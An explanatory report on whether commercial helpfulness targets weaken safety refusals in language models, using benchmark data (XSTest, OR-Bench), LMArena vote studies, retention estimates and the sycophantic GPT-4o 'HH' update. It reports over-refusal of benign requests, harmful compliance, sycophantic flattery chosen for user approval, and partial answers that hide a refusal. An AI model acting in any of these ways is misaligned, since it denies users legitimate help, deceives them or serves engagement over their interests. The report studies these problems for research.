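# Refusal Rates as a Commercial Metric: Whether Helpfulness Targets Weaken Safety Refusals in Deployed Language Models

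## What a refusal rate measures and how developers move it

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to decline some requests, such as those for a bomb design or a scam email. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it. Some refusals prevent harm, but others are mistakes, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process because the word suggests violence.

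Mistaken refusals annoy users, many of whom pay, so a developer has a commercial reason to cut refusals. The worry is that useful refusals will be cut too. This involves three claims that need separate evidence: that refusals cost a developer users, that developers change their refusal rules for that reason, and that safety falls as a result. Refusals might well drive users away without any loss of safety, if the developer responds by getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. It is hard to tell from a refusal rate whether that has happened, because the rate counts both mistaken refusals and refusals of dangerous requests.

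### Two errors in one number

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own policy would allow. Harmful compliance means answering a request that the policy says the system should decline. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two errors as conditional probabilities: the chance of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the chance of an unsafe output given a toxic one. Each has its own denominator. A raw refusal rate divides all refusals by all requests, so if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, then

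refusal rate = *h* × (1 − harmful compliance rate) + (1 − *h*) × over-refusal rate

When *h* is small, the second term is much larger than the first. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 are harmful, and the developer can run one of three systems.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 4,750 (95%) | 4,250 (85%) | 4,750 (95%) |
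| Benign requests refused | 19,900 (2%) | 4,975 (0.5%) | 4,975 (0.5%) |
| All refusals | 24,650 | 9,225 | 9,725 |
| Raw refusal rate | 2.47% | 0.92% | 0.97% |
| Harmful requests answered | 250 | 750 | 250 |

A developer that replaces A with either B or C can truthfully announce that refusals fell by more than 60%. The refusal rates of B and C differ by only 0.05 percentage points, or 500 requests in a million, and a change in the week's mix of users could easily produce a difference that small. But this difference matters because all 500 are harmful requests. B answers 750 harmful requests in total, and C answers 250.

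We can think of each system as scoring every request for suspected harm and refusing those that score above a cutoff, the refusal threshold. Some filters work exactly this way, but in a language model the score is implicit. To get from A to B, the developer keeps the same scores and raises the cutoff, so the system refuses fewer benign requests but also fewer harmful ones. To get from A to C, the developer improves discrimination, meaning that the scores of harmful and benign requests overlap less. Moving A's cutoff would not achieve this. A developer can also split the gain from better discrimination between fewer mistaken refusals and fewer harmful answers.

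Developers can also lower the refusal rate by changing the policy. Suppose the developer of System C decides that 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful requests, perhaps for explicit fiction written for adults, are acceptable. With the same error rates as before, C now refuses 3,800 of the 4,000 requests that remain forbidden and 4,980 of the 996,000 allowed ones, or 8,780 in total. It answers 200 harmful requests as the new policy defines them, but 1,195 as the old policy does, nearly five times as many as before the change. Its reliability is the same, since it still answers 5% of the 4,000 requests that both policies forbid. Whether the new policy is wise is a separate question. Erosion here means a rise in harmful compliance, measured against a fixed policy, that accompanies a fall in refusals. It shows most clearly among requests that the old and new policies treat alike.

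Real systems do produce pairs like B and C. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports results from a biosecurity screening task with 200 items, half stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 items and its Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89. But Sonnet 5 refused 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 benign items, while Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. The comparison is slightly awkward because the models' job was to screen the items, so even refusing a toxin stand-in left a defensive task undone, but it clearly shows that similar totals can include very different refusals.

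### Where developers set refusals

Refusals come out of a stack of decisions, and a developer can loosen one layer while tightening another.

Developers first write down what their systems should decline, for the people who label training data and sometimes for the public, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidelines from Google, OpenAI and Meta that all lean towards answering. Google tells its Gemini models to refuse only when no response could help the user without breaking policy, and OpenAI tells its model to assume good intentions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that a thief could use the same list, but treats this as human misuse and leaves it to sanctions against the user's account. Under this policy, refusing such requests counts as over-refusal even before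 a model is trained.

Developers then train the model to follow the policy. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model to make target replies to example prompts more probable. Most examples pair an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, and a small share pair a dangerous prompt with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict their preferences. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Whoever picks the examples and the reward therefore sets the threshold, whether or not they realise it. OpenAI's safe-completion training acts at this stage by rewarding limited answers in place of flat refusals.

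Small choices in safety training data can have a surprisingly large effect on false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals in this data into the refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the rationale that follows. The statements drove false refusals because their boilerplate wording encouraged models to react to superficial cues. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals, with only rare losses of safety, in models of up to 80 billion parameters. Model size also affects how much safety data is needed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments in which Meta varied the mix of safety and helpfulness data and tracked both rule violations and false refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety, and the two errors were harder to balance in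 the smaller model. A weaker model is presumably worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it falsely refuses more often for the same level of protection.

Safety classifiers are separate models that read the request, the reply or both, and can block the exchange. The threshold for blocking is often an explicit number. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which is much more specialised. An average over all users would hide how much more often working chemists are wrongly blocked. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attack, but they required more computing power. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a linear probe, which needs little computing power,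 before a heavier ensemble of classifiers. In a system like this, the first stage can be more sensitive because a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

System prompts are instructions that the developer, or a business customer, places ahead of the user's conversation. They need no retraining, so a developer can use them to change refusals in an afternoon. But they can increase refusals of benign prompts as well as toxic ones, and the trade-off varies by model. When Cui and colleagues added a prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 refused around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more benign ones, while Mistral's large model refused around 20% more toxic prompts and only around 10% more benign ones.

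Routing is the least visible of the five. A router selects which model answers each request, and a developer can configure it to send suspicious requests to a model with stricter training or weaker capabilities. If that model answers, the request isn't counted as a refusal, even though the more capable model never received it. The router may also send a harmless request to a model that refuses it.

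A refusal rate applies only to the configuration tested. Cui and colleagues tested models through their public APIs without system prompts, which allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't show how any consumer app behaves. Meta's Llama 3 team reported error rates with and without Llama Guard, its safety classifier, so readers could see the filter's effect.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench count over-refusal

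Measuring over-refusal requires benign requests that a model is likely to refuse, and these are rare in ordinary traffic. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can resemble a harmful one, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

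Human annotators sorted each reply into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, the last covering replies that object first and then answer anyway.

| Model tested | Safe prompts refused (fully + partly) | Unsafe prompts refused (fully + partly) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
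| Mistral 7B | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

Mistral 7B has the best result in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows that it complied fully with most of the unsafe prompts. GPT-4 came close to doing well on both measures. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the mistaken refusals to what they call lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a word like "kill" and misses the sentence around it. In the terms used above, this is poor discrimination, which developers could improve without moving any threshold.

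Counting refusals is error-prone. The quick method is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In XSTest, this method counted a GPT-4 reply that opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. On the unsafe prompts, phrase matching put Mistral 7B's refusal rate at 7.5%, while annotators found 23.5% full refusals and another 12.5% partial ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares detectors with human labels on replies to XSTest's 450 prompts. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of them, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%. A disagreement of several points is larger than many of the changes developers announce. *FalseReject* (2025) reports the usual two-way compliance rate and adds a second measure that sorts replies into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Safe partial compliance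 covers replies that answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the rest.

XSTest's prompts are short English questions, each asked once and on its own. Tests of this type don't show whether a harmless rewording would change the model's answer, a gap that *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) aims to fill. Passing XSTest also proves little, as its creators point out, because a finite test cannot rule out weaknesses it doesn't expose. The test became dated quickly, and by the time of OR-Bench, Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all 250 safe prompts.

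OR-Bench uses language models to generate its prompts instead of writing them by hand. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy, hate and self-harm. The same model then rewrote each one into five prompts meant to sound alarming but be harmless. A panel of three models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro) voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. The team tested 32 models from eight families.

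| Model | Safe prompts refused (hard set) | Toxic prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 (2023) | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 (2023) | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 (2024) | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-70b | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |

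The three releases of GPT-3.5-turbo look a lot like the move from A to B. Between the second and the third, refusals of safe prompts fell by about 26 percentage points and acceptance of toxic prompts rose by 30. A policy change at OpenAI is probably not the main cause, since acceptance rose in all ten categories, including self-harm (from 0 to 12%), and a policy change would normally affect only one or two. GPT-4o-08-06 does show that uneven pattern, accepting 61.6% of the toxic sexual prompts and under 19% in every other category. That could reflect a decision about sexual content or just weaker training there, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

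### Why a correlation of 0.89 does not settle the matter

Cui and colleagues found that, across the 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order. They conclude that most models trade over-refusal for safety. This is a fair description of those models, but it does not show that a developer has to make the trade.

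The correlation mostly reflects how widely developers' refusal thresholds vary compared with their skill at telling safe prompts from toxic ones. If every developer had equally good detection and differed only in its threshold, the correlation would be close to perfect, but a developer with a better detector could still refuse fewer safe prompts and accept fewer toxic ones than any of them. GPT-4-turbo and the last GPT-3.5-turbo both refused 12.7% of safe prompts, but GPT-4-turbo accepted only 3.5% of toxic prompts, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 37.9%. GPT-4-turbo was on the panel that decided which prompts were safe, which may bias the results in its favor. GPT-4-0125-preview was not on the panel, and it refused 12.1% of safe prompts and accepted 7.0% of toxic ones.

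The way the hard set was built may also inflate the correlation. By the benchmark's own estimate, up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the panel may be toxic. Over 80,000 prompts that would be some 1,400, more than the hard set contains. Cautious models refuse toxic prompts, and the hard set consists of prompts that several models refused, so mislabelled prompts should be concentrated there. A model that rightly refuses them then scores as over-refusing. Measuring the size of this effect would require relabelling the hard set by hand.

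Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both errors. DeepSeek-R1-7B had an even lower over-refusal rate, 0.26%, but a harmful compliance rate of 29.71%. These results conflict with OR-Bench partly because Hasan and Biswas count a reply as a failure only if its content is unsafe, while OR-Bench counts any toxic prompt that the model does not refuse. Their harmful-compliance figures also varied considerably with the model they used as judge.

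Comparing models of very unequal quality hides the trade-off that each developer faces, so the near-zero figure does not rule it out. Seeing the trade-off requires following a single model as its developer makes it safer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuning three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. In the two larger models, refusals of toxic prompts rose above 90%, while refusals of prompts that only sounded toxic rose above 20%.

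Their explanation runs as follows. Training a model to refuse prompt *x* also changes its reply to some other prompt *x′*, roughly in proportion to a similarity *K*(*x′*, *x*):

ΔP(refusal | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

*K* compares gradients, the directions in which each prompt pushes the model's internal parameters. If two prompts push in nearly the same direction, training on one also changes how the model responds to the other. Lu and colleagues found that *K* between toxic and toxic-sounding prompts stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse the toxic prompts also made the model refuse the toxic-sounding ones. They then added a stage before the safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, and report that over-refusal fell while safety held. However, they used XSTest's 250 safe prompts in this stage and also list XSTest among their five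 tests, so only the other four count as independent evidence.

A given model trained in a given way faces a trade-off between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, but a better model or training method can improve it. When a developer cuts refusals, the raw refusal rate does not show whether the trade-off improved or the model simply complies with more harmful requests. Distinguishing the two requires comparing both error rates before and after the change, under the same policy.

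### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

Developers knew about the problem by July 2023, when Meta published *Llama 2*, a paper on a family of open models. To test how safety data affects helpfulness, Meta trained six versions on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose steeply as the share grew, and the average helpfulness score stayed flat.

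The team also trained a classifier to spot false refusals and found that they became more common as safety data increased. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate was only about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which the team had designed to look dangerous but be harmless. One asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model refused on the ground that it was an illegal drug. Sample replies to another request, for comedy roast jokes, show roughly where the behaviour changed. The versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data wrote the jokes. At 25% the model said it could not, then offered some mild ones, and at 50% it offered only advice about respectful humour. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this because borderline prompts are such a small part of an ordinary test set, just as 500 harmful answers barely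 affect an average over a million requests.

An early version of the XSTest paper and other outside criticism appeared within months, and Meta responded by dropping Llama 2's original system prompt. On XSTest, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, and the model still did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe prompts. That is about as close as these tests can come to showing an improvement with no loss of safety, though the unsafe prompts are blunt one-line requests and don't measure how well the model would resist someone trying to trick it.

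Late in 2023, users on the forum Hacker News complained that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process. The OR-Bench results support the complaint, since Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the benchmark's full set of 80,000 safe prompts. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it claimed fewer unnecessary refusals. On the hard set, Cui and colleagues found that refusals fell only modestly, from 99.8% for Claude 2.1 to between 91.0% and 96.2% for the three Claude 3 models, with toxic acceptance at 1.9% or below. Those refusal rates are higher than in everyday use, because the hard set consists of prompts that leading models had already refused.

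The large drop in refusals came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 43.8% of the hard prompts and accepted 3.0% of the toxic ones, compared with 91.0% and 1.9% for Claude 3 Opus. On a set of 600 toxic prompts, that increase amounts to six or seven extra answers, so the newer model seems better able to distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones. Some of the improvement may be due to timing, however. Claude 3.5 appeared while the benchmark was being built, and if it was not used to choose the hard prompts, the selection did not inflate its refusal rate as it may have inflated those of older models. The figures also do not establish Anthropic's motive. The company plainly heard the complaints about Claude 2.1, but a forum thread and a benchmark cannot show whether it was losing customers over them.

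## How users respond when a model refuses

Only Anthropic's own records could show whether it was losing customers over Claude 2.1. Outsiders have had to rely on votes on a comparison website, ratings from paid participants and logs from free research chatbots. All three show that users dislike refusals, but there seems to be no public measurement of how many cancel a subscription or stop coming back because of them.

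### How a refusal loses a vote on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website for comparing language models. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it in 2023 and turned it into a company in 2025. A user types a prompt, and the site shows replies from two randomly chosen models side by side without naming the models. The user can vote for either reply, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Users had cast more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025 (Caoui, 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*).

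The site turns these votes into a leaderboard using Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If *R* is a model's rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings are equally likely to win a vote, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Developers cite their LMArena results when they announce models, so a vote can have commercial value even if the voter never pays for anything.

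Both models receive the same prompt, which makes the comparison fairer than one between the users of two different apps. But the setting puts refusals at a disadvantage, because the voter sees the refusal next to the other model's response, which is usually an answer. Someone using an ordinary chat app would have to open a second app to find out what they had missed. The voter is also the person who made the request, so the votes don't include the views of people it could harm, such as an ex-partner the voter wants help harassing.

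### Which refusals users punish

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the effect on 49,938 comparisons from the site, each pairing two replies to the same prompt. He separated ethical refusals, where the model objects on grounds of safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or information to answer (for example, it cannot look up today's gold price). He also separated refusals from disclaimers, which state a reservation but still attempt the task.

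No existing classifier made these distinctions, so Pasch built one. He searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which turned up about 6,700 comparisons, and hand-labelled 3,500 replies from them. He then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classifying text, on the labels. It assigned 88% of the replies in a held-out test set to the correct category out of five, and he ran it on the whole dataset.

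| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Some of this gap could arise because the models that refuse most are worse in other ways. To account for this, Pasch ran a regression that controlled for which two models were competing, the length of each reply and its similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by about 21. Users apparently mind a refusal more when the model declines on ethical grounds than when it lacks the ability to help.

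Users penalized ethical refusals less when the prompt was plainly sensitive. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags violence, hate, sexual content and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. Refusals did best on prompts about illegal activity, winning 15% and losing 34%. On violent prompts they did no better than on unflagged ones, winning 5% and losing 57%.

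Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals may have won more often because they were more useful, since Pasch counted a reply as a refusal even if it declined the request and then suggested a legal alternative.

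Even on prompts about illegal activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. A developer that trained on these votes without correction would be teaching its model to refuse less, even where refusing was right. Most of the lost votes came from other prompts, though. The moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of these were about things like edgy jokes or cheating in video games. The tool misses subtler harms, so some of those refusals were probably right, but a developer could win back a lot of votes by fixing only the mistaken ones.

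Pasch's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much refusals lower a model's leaderboard rating. Counting a tie as half a win, his regression implies that each ethical refusal reduces a model's expected score by about 0.35 of a win. A model that refuses 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds, the average in his data, would gain about 6 Elo points if it answered them all and voters liked those answers as much as its others. A model that refuses 10% would gain about 24. This is a modest incentive for most models, but it could change the order of two close rivals.

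### Softer refusals

A developer can also make refusals less annoying without answering any more dangerous requests. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for paid research participants. Each participant read eight queries, was assigned a reason for asking each one, and rated the replies, which produced 3,840 ratings. The queries looked harmless out of context. In one, the participant asked for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone who wanted material to offend particular groups.

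The researchers had GPT-4o write five replies to each query in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to something related, a partial answer and a full answer. Participants liked full answers best, whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between.

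In this experiment, the sample of "partial compliance" with the request for jokes observed that humour often involves wordplay and irony, but it contained no jokes and didn't mention that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues describe this strategy as creating an illusion of compliance, and it may appeal to users partly because they don't realise that the model has turned them down. OpenAI's safe-completion training also rewards limited answers. A limited answer can be open about its limits, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if it were. Zheng and colleagues also warn that vague cooperation could legitimise a harmful aim or let harmful details through.

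The participants were also role-playing, and the researchers could not check whether those told to imagine a malicious motive answered as a malicious user would. This may be one reason motive had so little effect on the ratings overall.

Zheng and colleagues found that nine current models seldom gave partial answers, although training on human preferences should encourage such answers if users prefer them to refusals. To find out why, they tested five widely used reward models, which score replies during training, and GPT-4o acting as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial answers below every kind of refusal, and several gave flat refusals their top score when the stated motive was malicious. But two of the reward models ranked full answers first even for queries that looked harmful, whatever the motive. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore raise or lower refusal rates,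 and users' preferences are only one influence on them.

### Risky prompts and market share

Refusals can also affect which company a user goes to. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, an unpublished paper from the London School of Economics, fit a discrete choice model to LMArena data. Economists use such models to work out how much people value a product's features from the choices they make. Each option has a value to the user, who usually picks the one with the highest value, with some randomness to cover whatever the economist can't observe. In the standard version, the chance of choosing model *j* is

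P(*j*) = exp(*V*_j) / Σ_k exp(*V*_k)

where *V*_j is the average value of model *j* and the sum runs over all the available models. Kireyev and Vitorino's model covers both the decision to send a safe or a risky prompt and the choice between language models, given that any of them might refuse. The simplest way to include refusals is to average over the two possible outcomes:

*V*_j = (1 − *r*_j) × *q*_j + *r*_j × *q*_0

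Here *r*_j is the chance that model *j* refuses, *q*_j is the value of its answer and *q*_0 is the value of a refusal.

As a made-up example, suppose users value a proprietary model's answers at 2, an open-source model's at 1, and a refusal at 0. On safe prompts neither model refuses, and 73% of users choose the proprietary one. On risky prompts the proprietary model refuses 60% of the time and the open-source model 10%, so their average values fall to 0.8 and 0.9. The proprietary model's share drops to 48%, even though users value its answers twice as much. If a regulator then required both models to refuse 60% of risky prompts, the open-source model's average value would fall to 0.4 and the proprietary model's share would rise to 60%.

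Kireyev and Vitorino report that, in real data, proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares but also refuse more, which allows weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. They conclude that forcing every developer to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

Some of the users a strict developer refuses can therefore go elsewhere. How many is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives only the direction of these effects and doesn't quantify users' taste for risky prompts. It is also unclear how much losing these users would hurt the developer. When a user leaves because a model won't write malware, the company loses some revenue but also avoids a legal and reputational risk.

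### From votes to revenue

LMArena's voters are unusual. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and other technically minded early adopters. Maths and coding made up 21% of English-language comparisons in his data, compared with 12% of ChatGPT conversations in 2024 and about 5% in 2025. Preferences also vary by language within the site. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists pairs of models whose ranking reverses depending on whether users write in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese.

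LMArena voters also don't pay for the models, and they don't give up a saved chat history when they switch. Most users of consumer chatbots don't pay either. Caoui cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that about 5% of ChatGPT users had a subscription. The rest have no subscription to cancel, though a company that hopes to turn them into paying customers later would still rather keep them.

How much a company loses from a refusal also depends on how users divide their business among companies. Caoui considers two extremes when estimating how much users gain from better models. Users either pick the best model for each prompt or commit to a single company for everything. The first kind of user takes a refused question elsewhere and comes back with the next one, so the company loses very little. The second kind weighs refusals against everything else the product does, and either puts up with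 them or leaves altogether. Both would cast the same vote on LMArena, so the votes don't distinguish between them.

Business customers may differ in how much caution they want from a model. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may lose more from one offensive answer than from a hundred needless refusals, and it might well pay extra for caution. A company that runs a role-play app may lose users if the model keeps refusing, because they often send risky prompts. Businesses may also encounter different refusals than consumers do. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between chat websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that give access to ostensibly the same model.

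### What refused users do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to measuring retention. He used logs from two free research platforms to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. Comparing refused and answered conversations directly would mislead, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner regardless of the reply.

His solution relies on the randomness in how language models produce text, which means that the same prompt can draw a refusal one day and an answer the next. In one log, ten conversations opened with an identical request for an invented episode of *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine of them and answered one. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts like these, and also adjusted statistically for content and risk across the full set of risky prompts, to estimate

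τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]

*T* = 1 means the model's first reply was a refusal. *Y*(1) indicates whether the user would send another message after a refusal, and *Y*(0) whether they would after an answer. τ is the average effect of refusing rather than answering on the chance that the user continues, among conversations where the model refused.

Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models, including Koala-13b, an early open model, where it shrank the raw gap from 21 points to 3, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, and fell to 13.4 and then 9.8 points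 in the next two versions he tested.

The effect also differed between groups of users. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance that a user would continue by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo users may have been more likely to continue after a refusal, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. Of the non-empty messages these users sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the original request.

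That last result shows why another message is an unreliable measure of satisfaction, since a user may send one to argue with a refusal or leave after getting what they wanted. The method also assumes that no unmeasured feature of a prompt, such as the wording of a jailbreak, affects both the refusal and what the user does next. Kireyev cautions against applying his figures to consumer products, since the people on these platforms were often enthusiasts and testers.

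Users who leave a conversation do not necessarily leave the product. Kireyev cites work by Li and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. This suggests that one bad exchange can matter, but those were failures to complete a banking task, and some of the users might have given up anyway.

A developer could settle how users respond to refusals with an A/B test, giving two groups of users different versions of a model and comparing what they do. Kireyev points out that testing a looser refusal policy this way would mean deliberately answering risky prompts that the existing policy forbids. A developer could avoid much of that problem by testing only a fix for mistaken refusals, then comparing cancellations between the two groups some months later. The results would be commercially sensitive, which may be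 why none seem to be public.

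## GPT-4o: training and selecting a model on user approval

OpenAI runs A/B tests on ChatGPT, and the result of one became public after the winning model proved sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users excessively. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default, and OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025 within days of releasing it. Reporters and OpenAI have since described how the company trained the update and why it chose that version over others. This is the clearest case of a commercial metric deciding which model ships, but it bears on refusals only indirectly because the fault was sycophancy.

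### Turning users' choices into a reward

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), ChatGPT did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal for GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

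OpenAI does not seem to have published the details of LUPO, but the standard way to learn from choices like these is to train a reward model. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, the developer adjusts *r* until the formula

P(user prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)))

fits the choices that users made. This is the same curve as LMArena's Elo formula, except that the scores belong to single replies instead of whole models. One person involved described the process to Schechner and colleagues as training a model "to copy the users" and then using it to "max out the score".

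The important difference from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is that users, not paid annotators, judge the responses. An annotator working from written guidelines can prefer a refusal to a fluent, accurate answer about breaking into someone's email, but the user who asked for that answer has little reason to.

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user approval barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LMArena, it did far better than expected. A likely reason is that LMArena collects almost exactly the same kind of vote that was used in the training. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default in May 2024 and went to the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI also tracked how much the model added to the number of daily users, and someone who had worked on it described the increase as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept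 using user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe. Schechner and colleagues do not specify what those staff feared, so the warning may not have been about refusals.

### How version HH won

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account of the April update, a *New York Times* article for which the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial because colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

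For the update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. They A/B tested the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety with some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

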